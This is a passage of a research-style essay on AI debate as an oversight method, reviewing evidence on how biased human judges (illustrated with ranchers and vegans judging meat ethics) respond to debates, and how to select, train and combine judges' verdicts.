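so *q* is about 0.32 and *b* about 0.54. With so few judges, either number could be off by 0.4. Taken at face value, a mild belief about aeroplanes pulled harder than the truth did, and about as hard as the average partisan bias in the experiments that Ditto and colleagues collected. The judges had no community to answer to on this subject, and they were only 58% confident on average when they began.

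Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% among its 80 judges, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. In debate, confidence rose less, from 58% to 68%. Accuracy rose significantly in debate but not in consultancy, which doesn't prove that the two differ. The gap in final accuracy, 57.6% in debate and 48.8% in consultancy, is small enough to be chance. The gap between the changes is larger, but that comparison favors debate, whose judges began 10 points lower and had more room to improve. Only 32 of the 80 people in consultancy held the false general belief, so the two groups were not alike to begin with.

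Carro and colleagues also tested whether the effect of a debate carries over to related claims. Another 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had really changed their mind about supersonic aircraft should get this right too. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, because the final score is close to the 57.6% scored by people who were asked about the same claim they had read about. But 58.4% was not reliably better than guessing, and the true difference between the two groups could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment doesn't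 settle whether the benefit transfers.

The study has two further limitations. No specialist checked the statements, which the researchers wrote themselves from sources such as NASA. And although prior beliefs clearly mattered, the judges probably had little reason to want them to be true. They are like the rancher who starts far from Alice's conclusion but gives her arguments close to their proper weight. The results are fairly encouraging for judges like him, but they provide little evidence about the rancher who ignores her arguments because of his neighbours.

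### Showing both sides without a full debate

Judges can also have a prior belief about the AI system itself. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people answered two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They discussed each question with an OpenAI model and then answered again. Half also read an argument for each answer before the discussion. The model's own answer was right on three of every four questions.

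On average, people who had not read the two arguments multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 5, and those who had read them by about 3. Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model, but it had no reliable effect on overall accuracy. The group that read them ended at 73% and the other group at 69%, while anyone who copied the model would have scored 75%. The arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

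In their second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. All of them saw the model's answer, and half also received its suggestions about what to check. The suggestions made no difference overall; accuracy was 73% in one group and 74% in the other. People in both groups grew more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

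This matters for debate because a judge may know or guess which side a model would take if asked directly. On a question of contract law, most people will lean towards that side. A rancher who thinks that AI systems are made by city people who look down on him might lean away from it. Another reason to assign sides at random is that it hides the model's own opinion.

*Argumentative Experience* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) is an older study of people with opinions on controversial issues. It compared debates between several characters played by language models with a more traditional presentation of information retrieved by a search. According to Carro and colleagues, the debates did not change people's beliefs any more than the traditional presentation did, though they gave some protection to people with a strong tendency towards confirmation bias.

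### Language models as stand-ins for biased judges

A developer who cannot find enough ranchers to serve as judges might use a language model to simulate one. The 2018 debate proposal already has a model do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues tested several models as judges of the same scientific claims. Because the models could already give most of the correct answers, the researchers prompted each one to adopt either the true or the false general belief.

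| Judge | False belief, before | False belief, after | True belief, before | True belief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 86.4% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% | 97.0% | 100% |

Debate pushed two of the models further towards the false belief they had been instructed to hold, whereas people with a false belief moved towards the truth. This may be due more to the instructions than to bias. The model was told to respond authentically from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its assigned belief may just be following the first instruction. Debate did not reliably help models without an assigned belief either. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%,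 but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was just short of statistical significance.

Rahman and colleagues got a different result from a similar method. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges and had it judge in their place. It was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters also knew this profile, compared with 70.1% for the real people. It reached the same verdict as the person it was imitating about two thirds of the time, where chance would give half. Because the simulated judges were more accurate than the people, they lacked some of the errors that a developer would want to study. Simulated ranchers are therefore a poor guide to real ones, since the simulated judges were too stubborn in the earlier experiment and too accurate in this one.

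### From factual claims to moral ones

These experiments give a developer some reason for optimism about the factual parts of the meat debate. A debate will probably help a rancher who believes a wrong figure for methane more than a single adviser who might be arguing for either side, and it is less likely to talk him out of a correct figure. The developer should still expect many mistakes, since 30% of the answers about COVID-19 and 42% of those about unfamiliar science were wrong after the debates.

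The moral parts differ because they have no verified answers to score judges against. Carro and colleagues could call 15 extra votes for one answer an improvement only because supersonic airliners did fly, which made that answer correct.

Neither team varied what a conclusion meant for a judge's group. Rahman and colleagues came closer, since views on vaccines and masks can signal membership of a political camp. But they selected judges by their beliefs about the virus, so someone who distrusted vaccines after a bad reaction and someone who distrusted them because everyone at church did would both have qualified.

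Carro and colleagues explain that experiments on debate mostly use questions with right answers because a change of mind on a subjective question would not show that anyone had judged better. The only exception they name is their own 2025 study of moral dilemmas, in which the judge was a language model. Their account implies that no experiment has yet combined human judges, AI debaters and moral questions. Human voters on debate.org often judged moral questions, but the debaters were also human, and the voters chose what to read.

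### The missing experiment

Carro and colleagues suggest that a study of subjective questions would need other measures, such as bias and fairness. The swap test supplies one. A researcher could reuse the debate about the protest on the steps of the county office. She would assign each judge at random to one version, with either ranchers or vegans protesting, and to one of three conditions:

- a description of the protest, with no arguments
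- the description and a consultancy, with half the advisers arguing for each side
- the description and a debate between Alice and Bob

*D* measures how much the verdicts of ranchers and vegans depend on who was protesting. Suppose *D* is 35 points among judges who read only the description. If it falls to 15 points after a debate, the arguments have made people attend more to what the police did and less to whose protest it was. If it rises to 50 points, Bob and Alice have given each side better excuses for judging by who was protesting. The consultancy condition would show whether the change depends on having an opponent or whether any argument would produce it.

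The researcher should choose judges by the group they belong to. She should ask for their moral views, and whether the cause of a protest ought to matter, several weeks before the debate so that their answers do not influence their verdicts. Alice and Bob should be about evenly matched, because if Alice wins 98% of the votes in every cell, the votes will be too lopsided to reveal bias. At the end, the researcher should ask the judges who was protesting, since a long debate might lower *D* only by making them forget.

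To have an 80% chance of detecting that debate had cut *D* from 35 points to 17.5, she would need about 510 judges in each cell. Two groups, two versions and three conditions make 12 cells, or roughly 6,100 people, whereas Carro and colleagues analysed 507 across all their human experiments, including those on panels. The judges would cost around $18,000, at 11 minutes each and the $16 an hour that Rahman and colleagues paid for their survey. Finding 3,000 ranchers would be much harder than raising that money, so a first attempt would more sensibly use American liberals and conservatives, and protests that divide them.

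Even then, *D* would include any honest expectations about how each side's protesters behave. A second experiment could separate identity from prior belief by using a moral question that hardly anyone has considered, such as whether it would be wrong to build a living organism out of mirror-image molecules, one of the unfamiliar topics from 2026. Before the debate, the researcher would tell some judges, chosen at random, that most people in their own group condemn the idea, and tell others that most people in their group accept it. Because the assignment is random, the two sets of judges should have the same prior beliefs on average. A judge might still treat the opinion of people he respects as evidence, so a third set could hear the opinion of an equally well-informed group to which they do not belong. If the researcher invented any of these opinions, she would have to tell the judges afterwards.

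Researchers should then repeat both experiments with debaters trained on one group's verdicts. A model that has never debated before ranchers has had no chance to learn what persuades them, so a low *D* in the first round might rise after this training.

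## Whether abler or better trained judges are less biased

The remedies that Irving and colleagues suggested for biased judges included giving more weight to people who judge well and teaching people to judge better. Both depend on abler judges also being fairer. A famous experiment suggested instead that people with the best reasoning skills are the most partisan, but most attempts to replicate this result have failed. The best evidence of resistance to group identity now comes from professional judges deciding legal questions.

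### Reading a table of numbers

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave Americans a table that is easy to misread. Some read that the numbers came from a skin cream trial, and others that they came from a gun control study. One version of the gun control table looked like this.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
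| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with gun control, or 75%, and in 107 of the 128 without it, or 84%, so the cities with gun control did better. A hurried reader compares only 223 with 107 and decides that gun control makes crime worse. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (2024), which uses the same numbers, describes this as a common error. Swapping the two column headings reverses the right answer, so the researchers could make either conclusion correct without changing a number.

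They also measured numeracy, the ability and disposition to use quantitative information. In the skin-cream version, more numerate people did substantially better. In the gun-control version, they did better only when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, highly numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the gun-control table than less numerate ones did.

Kahan's explanation is that people use their skill selectively. A reader accepts the tempting wrong answer without checking it if he likes what it says. Otherwise he looks for a flaw, but he finds one only if he is good enough with numbers.

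Some invented figures show how this could widen the gap between the parties. Suppose that everyone rechecks the table 80% of the time when the tempting answer is unwelcome and 30% of the time when it is welcome. An able reader who rechecks gets the right answer 90% of the time, a less able one 40% of the time, and anyone who doesn't recheck gets it wrong. The able reader is then right 72% of the time when the truth suits him and 27% when it doesn't, a gap of 45 points. The less able reader is right 32% and 12% of the time, a gap of 20 points. Both have the same motive, but the able reader's answers depend more on his politics. He is also right more often in both cases, so a developer might still prefer him. In the experiment, however, numeracy gave no advantage when the right answer was unwelcome.

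Kahan had reported a similar pattern in 2013 using the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, which only 13% of his 1,750 participants gave. He told some participants that people who accept climate change do better on the test, told others that people who doubt it do better, and asked whether the test was a good measure of open-mindedness. People tended to approve of the test when told that their own side did better on it, and this tendency was strongest among those with the highest scores. Kahan argues that reflective people are quicker to see what a piece of evidence means for their group. A reflective rancher might notice before his neighbours that Alice's opening remark about pain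 in calves leads towards an argument against branding.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, registered their analysis plan before testing about 3,000 people. They found no general tendency for political bias to increase with numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, had found motivated reasoning, but no more of it among numerate people than among others. Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically charged numerical information*, found that numerate people were more accurate whether or not the right answer was welcome.

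Kahan objected to some of these claims in an email to Ballarini and Sloman, reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. He said that their study differed from his in size and in how widely its participants varied in numeracy and politics. The objection is reasonable because motivated numeracy is a claim that one gap is larger than another, and a small sample can easily miss such a difference.

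Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed their study to meet it. They tested 2,355 people, about twice as many as the original study, from a panel that represents the American population. One of the original authors had confirmed beforehand that the panel was good enough. Each person saw a table on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

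People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy did not change this gap. The same increase in numeracy raised accuracy by 11.1 points when the right answer was welcome and 11.0 points when it was unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was smaller among more numerate people (2 points) than among less numerate ones (19 points). But only about 470 people saw that table, and the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.089), so it is not good evidence that numeracy removes bias.

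Stagnaro and his co-authors also asked whether prior beliefs could explain the 9.3-point gap. When they accounted for what people already believed about the policy, a gap of 8.1 points remained, and prior belief had a separate effect of 6.1 points. This suggests that group identity and prior belief both influence a judge, although people's groups may also have shaped their prior beliefs. More numerate people did not rely on their prior beliefs more than others did.

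Stagnaro and colleagues counted one successful replication by an independent team (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results, not including their own failed replication. At least one of the failures provides little evidence about numeracy. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire et al., 2022) found no difference between Democrats and Republicans in how 1,114 people read tables about the pandemic, so there was no partisan gap for numeracy to widen.

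The claim that skill makes people more partisan therefore has little support as a general rule. Results from Stagnaro and colleagues suggest skill makes people more accurate but leaves the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers about the same size. A developer can recruit numerate judges for the factual parts of the meat debate without much worry that they will be more partisan than other judges, though she has little reason to expect them to be less so.

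Skill might also matter less in a debate than in this task. Readers of the table had to work out for themselves that they should compare proportions. In a debate, the debater arguing against the tempting answer would tell the judge to divide 223 by 298, and the judge would only have to follow the calculation. And Alice's argument that an animal's pain matters as much as a person's involves no calculation.

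### Judges, lawyers and law students

Professional training might reduce bias even though general ability doesn't. *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) compared 253 sitting American state judges with 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Everyone decided two cases that depended on an ambiguous law. In each case, the researchers varied one legally irrelevant detail that mattered to people's cultural groups.

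In the first case, a group had left 400 large reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve on the Mexican border. The law banned leaving "junk, or other debris" there, and participants had to decide whether the containers counted. Half read that the group wanted to help people crossing the border illegally, and half read that it was building a fence to keep them out. In the second case, a police officer had warned a family planning centre that a job applicant secretly belonged to a campaign on the other side of the abortion debate. The law punished officials who "knowingly" disclosed confidential information, and participants had to decide whether an officer who did not know about the law could break it knowingly. In one version the centre gave out free information on birth control and abortion services, and in the other it was a religious centre that counselled women on alternatives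 to abortion.

Among the public, 77% of hierarchical individualists found the immigrant-aid group guilty of littering, but only 41% found the fence builders guilty. Among egalitarian communitarians, 52% found the immigrant-aid group guilty and 74% found the fence builders guilty. The table below shows how many percentage points more likely people were to find a violation when that result suited their cultural group, with 95% margins of error. Each figure is roughly half the *D* that a swap test would give, because *D* adds two groups' biases and this measure averages them.

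| | Water containers | Police officer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 ± 9 | 16 ± 9 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 ± 20 | 15 ± 18 | 12 ± 14 |
| Lawyers | −1 ± 22 | 5 ± 19 | 2 ± 14 |
| Judges | −6 ± 20 | −5 ± 14 | −5 ± 12 |

The judges showed no sign of favouring their own groups. Their average bias was 27 points lower than the public's, with a margin of error of 14 points, but their true bias could still be as high as 7 points. The evidence for lawyers is weaker, since their results fit a bias of 5 points as well as they fit no bias. The students' average fell between the lawyers' and the public's, but the sample was too small to show that students differed from the public or were biased at all.

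Part of the lawyers' result may come from how easy they found the second case. Between 82% and 95% of them ruled that the officer had broken the law, whatever their cultural group and whichever centre he had warned. When nearly everyone agrees on a verdict, little bias can show up. The water container case is a better test because lawyers disagreed about it more, but its margin of error is 22 points.

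Kahan and colleagues explain the judges' neutrality with "situation sense", a term from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. Lawyers learn to recognise a dispute as one of a familiar type, much as strong chess players recognise a position, and to focus on the features that matter for that type. In a case that other people see as being about abortion, the judge sees a question about what the word "knowingly" covers.

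The study did not randomly assign people to legal training, so it cannot show that training caused the neutrality. Fair-minded people may be more likely to become judges, and the judges who volunteered for the study may have been unusual. But general ability is an unlikely explanation. In another study, state judges averaged 1.23 out of 3 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, compared with about 0.65 for the public. If reflection made people more partisan, as Kahan's 2013 results suggested, the judges should have been more biased than the public, unless their training more than offset this effect.

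### Whether the neutrality extends beyond the law

When the same participants rated the dangers of global warming, legal marijuana and other controversial matters, judges and lawyers divided along cultural lines, as the public did. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional judgement resists identity-protective cognition only within the profession's own field.

That conclusion compares two different measurements. The legal cases were an experiment in which one irrelevant detail changed, while on the risk questions judges only gave their opinions. Judges could disagree about marijuana because they had read different things, even if each had weighed the evidence fairly. Showing that their neutrality is limited to legal questions would require a non-legal swap test, perhaps using the gun-control table.

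An earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues discuss, is more worrying for moral debates. Judges' politics did not affect whether they would admit evidence that the death penalty deters murder, but did affect whether they thought the death penalty constitutional. Kahan and colleagues do not count the second result as bias, because deciding constitutionality requires a moral judgement, and judges with different values will reasonably decide it differently. Whether eating meat is wrong is entirely a question of that kind. A retired judge might ignore that Bob is defending ranchers, but her values would still influence her verdict, and she would have learned no rule in her legal training for which values to apply.

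### What training for moral debates would involve

Law students have many decided cases to learn from, and lawyers generally agree about which facts are irrelevant. Teachers mark students' answers, and higher courts overturn judges' rulings. The social scientist Howard Margolis, whose account of expertise Kahan and colleagues use, thinks that experts tune their perception by repeatedly reviewing their successes and failures. A moral judge has no such record to review. If a developer created one by marking verdicts on meat as right or wrong, she would be teaching the judges her own opinion, and their later agreement would show only that they had learned it.

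The developer could still train judges in skills that do not depend on knowing the right answer to a moral debate. Judges could practise on factual debates that have an answer key and find out how often they are right when they feel 90% sure. They could practise separating "this premise is false" from "I don't like where this leads". They could also decide pairs of cases that differ only in which group did what, then compare their verdicts. A rancher who excuses ranchers for blocking a road but condemns vegans for doing the same would have to explain the difference or revise one of the verdicts. This would make him more consistent, but not necessarily right. To find out whether the training works, the developer should assign recruits to it at random and compare the trained and untrained groups on cases that neither has seen.

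Moral philosophers have years of practice in analysing arguments, but the evidence on whether this makes them less biased is discouraging. In a 2015 article in *Cognition*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem in different orders. They also used a puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people, in which one programme will save 200 of them for certain and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. People tend to choose the certain option when the puzzle describes it as saving 200 lives, and the gamble when it says that 400 will die, although the outcomes are identical.

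The order and wording of the cases influenced philosophers as much as they influenced other academics. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or when the researchers made people wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not test group identity. No community expects its members to prefer one order of trolley problems, so a philosopher whose judgments depend on the order might still judge her own group's conclusions fairly. But every debate has an order and a wording, and the debaters control much of the wording. A developer who hired philosophers to avoid one kind of bias would still have to deal with the effects of order and wording.

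### Choosing judges by temperament

A developer could also select people for how they approach evidence, such as by choosing those with more science curiosity, meaning they enjoy learning about science for its own sake. In 2017, Kahan, Asheley Landrum and colleagues measured this trait by asking people about their interests and looking at what they chose to read. Liberals and conservatives who know more about science tend to be further apart on global warming. The gap did not grow in this way with curiosity, and more curious people on both sides were more concerned about the risk. In an experiment, curious people tended to choose a news story with a surprising finding over a predictable one, even when the surprise went against their politics.

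This evidence is promising but limited. The comparison of opinions cannot show that curiosity caused the difference. The experiment measured what people wanted to read, but a debate judge has to read both sides. Nobody has shown that a curious rancher weighs Alice's argument more fairly after reading it.

Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and take it seriously. Questionnaires measure it by asking, for example, whether people should consider evidence that conflicts with their beliefs. The disposition seems desirable in a judge, but a high score doesn't guarantee agreement. In 2016 Kahan and Jonathan Corbin reported that liberals and conservatives with high scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores. Jonathan Baron, the psychologist who developed the idea, disputed their interpretation. Kahan and Corbin's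 survey recorded people's opinions, not how they had weighed any particular argument, so open-minded people on each side may have been reading widely among sources they had some reason to trust. Applicants for a paid job would also have a reason to exaggerate their open-mindedness, since people know it is a virtue.

Selecting judges who enjoy hard thinking does not look promising either. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) found that this trait, called need for cognition, did not change how far people's attitudes to climate change biased their reading of evidence. Rejecting applicants who crave certainty is also unlikely to help. A 2022 study by Guay and Johnston found "no evidence that epistemic needs promote" politically motivated reasoning, as quoted by Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined the study. Epistemic needs here include the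 desire for certainty.

### When a trait brings a group with it

Recruiters have good reason to prefer able judges, since they make fewer mistakes on questions with right answers. Recruiters have some reason to hope that training in a shared method would reduce identity effects, at least where everyone agrees on what is irrelevant. But none of the evidence justifies exempting judges from a swap test because they passed a reasoning test or have a law degree.

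Selection can also change which groups the judges come from. Suppose half of the applicants are ranchers and half are vegans, and the vegans score half a standard deviation higher on some trait. If the developer takes the top half of all applicants, 60% of her judges will be vegans. If she takes the top tenth, about 71% will be. The imbalance grows as the standard gets stricter, and it could easily change the verdicts more than any gain in fairness from the trait would.

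In the study of judges, the lawyers were about 0.6 standard deviations more egalitarian than the public, so a developer who hired lawyers for their training would also get a more egalitarian pool. Liberals and conservatives did equally well on the Cognitive Reflection Test in Kahan's national sample, but he cites several studies in which religious people scored lower. A developer who chose judges by that test might get a pool that looks balanced by party but has too few religious people, which would matter a great deal in a debate about assisted dying.

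The questions can favour one group. A rancher who reads widely about cattle breeding may score low on a curiosity scale that asks about space documentaries. The developer can avoid some of this bias by ranking ranchers against ranchers and vegans against vegans, then hiring the top scorers from each group. In the example above, the ranchers she hires will score lower on average than the vegans. Their lower scores matter less than keeping ranchers in the pool, because the evidence that any of these traits makes people fairer is weak.

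## Combining the verdicts of judges from different groups

A developer who has hired both ranchers and vegans still has to combine their votes into one verdict. Irving and colleagues suggested the simplest method, a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but it can do harm when they make the same ones.

### Random errors and shared errors

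The argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem applies to a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. It assumes that each judge has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that the judges' errors are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single judge, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

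A judge of a moral debate can be called "right" when they choose the side with the better argument. In the earlier model of who wins a debate, an unbiased judge is right 73% of the time when one argument is better by *q* = 1. A panel of three such judges is right 82% of the time, and a panel of eleven is right 95% of the time.

Now suppose Alice has the better argument by the same margin, but every judge is a rancher with an identity bias of *b* = 2. One rancher picks her 27% of the time, a panel of three 18% of the time, and a panel of eleven 5% of the time. Larger panels are wrong more often because *p* is below 50%.

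A good average record can hide this problem. If the better argument supports the ranchers' favoured conclusion in half of all debates, a single rancher chooses the better argument 61% of the time, the average of 95% and 27%. Eleven independent judges who are each right 61% of the time would be right 78% of the time as a panel. Eleven ranchers would be right only 52% of the time, less often than one rancher alone, because they tend to make their mistakes in the same debates.

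*SLMJury* (2026), a study of language models as judges, gives a formula for this effect. If each of *K* judges errs with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the variance of the share who err is

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] ÷ *K*

When ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as judges are added. In the example, the ranchers' errors have a correlation of about 0.49, so adding ranchers cannot reduce the variance much below what two independent judges would achieve. The language models had the same problem, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. The researchers formed ten three-judge juries from the five best models, and the best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

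UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats random and systematic errors differently for this reason. It expects random errors to average out over training, leaving only systematic errors to address, and suggests that one way to reduce these is to find the right number and type of judges.

Shared error also changes what a unanimous verdict means. According to *When Consensus Acquits*, the standard theory since Condorcet assumes independent judges, so every extra vote to convict makes guilt more likely. The paper contrasts this with the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, where a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. It argues that this rule can make sense wherever somebody might have captured the judges. A debate developer need not reverse unanimous verdicts, but she should give less weight to agreement among eleven ranchers than to agreement between ranchers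 and vegans.

### A pool of ranchers and vegans

A vote can work even when judges are biased, if their biases point in opposite directions. With *q* = 1 and *b* = 2 as before, a rancher accepts the better-argued case against eating meat 27% of the time and a vegan accepts it 95% of the time, so the expected support for it depends on the mix of judges. The last column of this table shows a second way to combine the judgements, using the judges' confidence.

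| Ranchers in the pool | Expected share of votes for the better argument | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | +1.0 |
| 60% | 54% | +0.6 |
| 70% | 47% | +0.2 |
| 80% | 41% | −0.2 |

A large panel that decides by majority vote would usually choose the worse argument once ranchers make up more than about 66% of its members. A panel of 50 ranchers and 50 vegans would choose the better argument more than 99% of the time, even though every member is strongly biased. A panel of 70 ranchers and 30 vegans would choose it about 21% of the time, and a larger panel with the same proportions would do worse.

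These figures assume a large bias. With a more realistic *b* of 0.5, even a rancher picks Alice's better argument 62% of the time, so a large panel would reach the right verdict whatever its mix of judges. The mix matters only when the two arguments are closer in quality. If Alice's argument is better by only 0.2, with the same *b*, a large panel would reach the wrong verdict once ranchers exceed about 69% of the pool.

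Most panels will be much smaller, so their verdicts will also depend on which judges are drawn. With *q* = 1 and *b* = 2, a panel of three ranchers chooses the better argument 18% of the time, two ranchers and a vegan 45%, one rancher and two vegans 93%, and three vegans 99%. A developer who draws three judges at random will therefore reward the same performance very differently from one debate to the next. She could instead put two ranchers and two vegans on every panel and count a tie as half a win for each debater.

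Combining verdicts from different groups can cancel only the errors on which the groups differ. Liu and colleagues changed people's verdicts by changing how one side presented its case, and ranchers and vegans may be equally susceptible to this influence.

### Using confidence as well as votes

A majority vote ignores how sure the judges are. A vegan who is 95% certain that Alice is right counts no more than one who is 51% certain. The developer could instead ask each judge for a probability, convert it to log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), and take the average. If judges' stated confidence matches their chance of voting for Alice in the model, a rancher reports log-odds of *q* − *b* = −1 and a vegan *q* + *b* = +3. When ranchers make up a share *x* of the pool, the average is

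*q* + *b*(1 − 2*x*)

When ranchers make up 70% of the pool, the average is +0.2, so the better argument wins on the average, although it would lose the vote. The average falls below zero only when ranchers exceed 75% of the pool.

Averaging log-odds also gives debaters less reason to stir up one group against the other. Suppose Bob makes a remark about city people that increases the ranchers' loyalty to his side by 0.5 and the vegans' loyalty to Alice by the same amount. In a balanced pool, Alice's share of the vote falls from 61% to 58%, because Bob wins over some ranchers and nearly all the vegans were already voting for her. The average log-odds stays at +1, so Bob gains nothing from the remark.

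But averaging works only if judges report their confidence honestly. In the 70/30 pool, ranchers are 73% sure that Bob is right. If they claimed to be 79% sure, the average would favour Bob. For factual questions, the developer can discourage exaggeration by paying judges according to their Brier score, because a judge expects the best score when he reports the probability he believes. That method needs an answer key, so it would not work for a moral claim like "eating meat is wrong".

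People can also exaggerate without meaning to. A judge whose identity depends on the answer may feel completely certain. One judge at 99.9% has log-odds of about 7, enough to outweigh six opponents who are each 73% sure. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a study of language models that score other models' work, found a related problem with simple averages, which performed worse when the jury included judges with large biases because every judge had equal weight. The developer could limit the influence of overconfident judges by capping each judge's confidence at, say, 95%.

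### What happened when people judged in groups

Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining judgements in their 2026 study of debates about unfamiliar science. To test voting, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had already judged the same debate alone. In half of the groups, most members held the true general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and in the other half most held the false one. They compared a simple majority vote with one that gave more weight to judges who said they were more confident.

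| Method | Groups | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | All | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Majority vote | True-belief majority | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Majority vote | False-belief majority | 19.4% | 41.7% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | All | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | True-belief majority | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | False-belief majority | 19.4% | 44.4% |

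Confidence-weighted voting had the highest accuracy of any method tried with people, and its rise from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). That test shows that debate improved the groups' answers, but not that groups beat individuals. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, about 59% of individual judges were right after the debate. Unweighted group voting was right 62.5% of the time, but with only 72 groups, that figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. The benefit of weighting is even less certain, because it raised the number of groups with the right answer only from 45 to 47, and the same difference of two groups existed before the debate.

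The results for the two kinds of majority fit the jury theorem. Among people who judged alone in the main debate experiment, those with the true general belief ended 26 points ahead of those with the false one. When groups decided by majority vote, the gap was 42 points. Voting made the groups with the true belief more accurate but did not help the groups with the false belief, whose members were still wrong more often than right.

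Among people in this study who had judged a debate, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. But on questions about meat, judges' confidence may reflect loyalty to their group as well as knowledge.

Discussing the debate made judges more confident but did not clearly make them more accurate. In one experiment, 127 people discussed the question for three to ten minutes in small groups, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another, 105 people each discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and their confidence also rose by 5 points.

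In the same study's language-model panels, discussion sometimes led judges to abandon a correct minority view. When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority after the debate changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges with the true belief changed their answers more often than those with the false one. Accuracy did not change reliably between panels of three and seven judges for any method.

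Discussion did improve the performance of seven-member panels that mixed different models and gave them different personal backgrounds, from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = 0.006). Carro and colleagues changed the models and the backgrounds together, so they cannot say which kind of diversity helped. They also did not test a vote with diverse panels, the arrangement most relevant to a developer whose judges include ranchers and vegans.

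### Partisan crowds and mixed juries

Discussion has improved accuracy in other settings, even among people who share a political bias. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, asked Democrats and Republicans for numerical answers to factual questions on which the parties tend to differ. Participants then saw the average answer of several others from their own party and could revise their own. Their answers became more accurate, and the two parties moved closer together, although neither had seen the other's answers.

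This is good news for the factual parts of the meat debate. If ranchers guess how much methane cattle emit and see each other's guesses, those with extreme guesses may move towards the middle. The group gets closer to the truth because better-informed people change their answers less than others do. But when the question is whether eating meat is wrong, the ranchers who refuse to change their answers may be the best informed or only the most loyal. Becker also points out in George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think, New Study Finds* that the participants were motivated to be accurate, and that groups with other motives need more research.

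In 2006, Samuel Sommers ran a study closer to a debate panel. He assigned people to 29 mock juries of six, some all white and others with four white and two black members, and showed them the trial of a black man accused of sexual assault. The mixed juries deliberated longer, discussed more facts of the case and made fewer factual mistakes. White jurors on mixed juries raised more facts and made fewer errors than those on all-white juries, so black jurors' contributions did not explain the whole difference. White jurors on mixed juries were also less likely to think the defendant guilty before the discussion began.

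That last result suggests that a rancher might judge a debate more carefully if he knows that vegans are on the panel. Their presence might also make him more defensive by reminding him of what is at stake for his group. Sommers studied race in a criminal trial, where white jurors may have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced, but few ranchers would be embarrassed to appear sympathetic to ranching.

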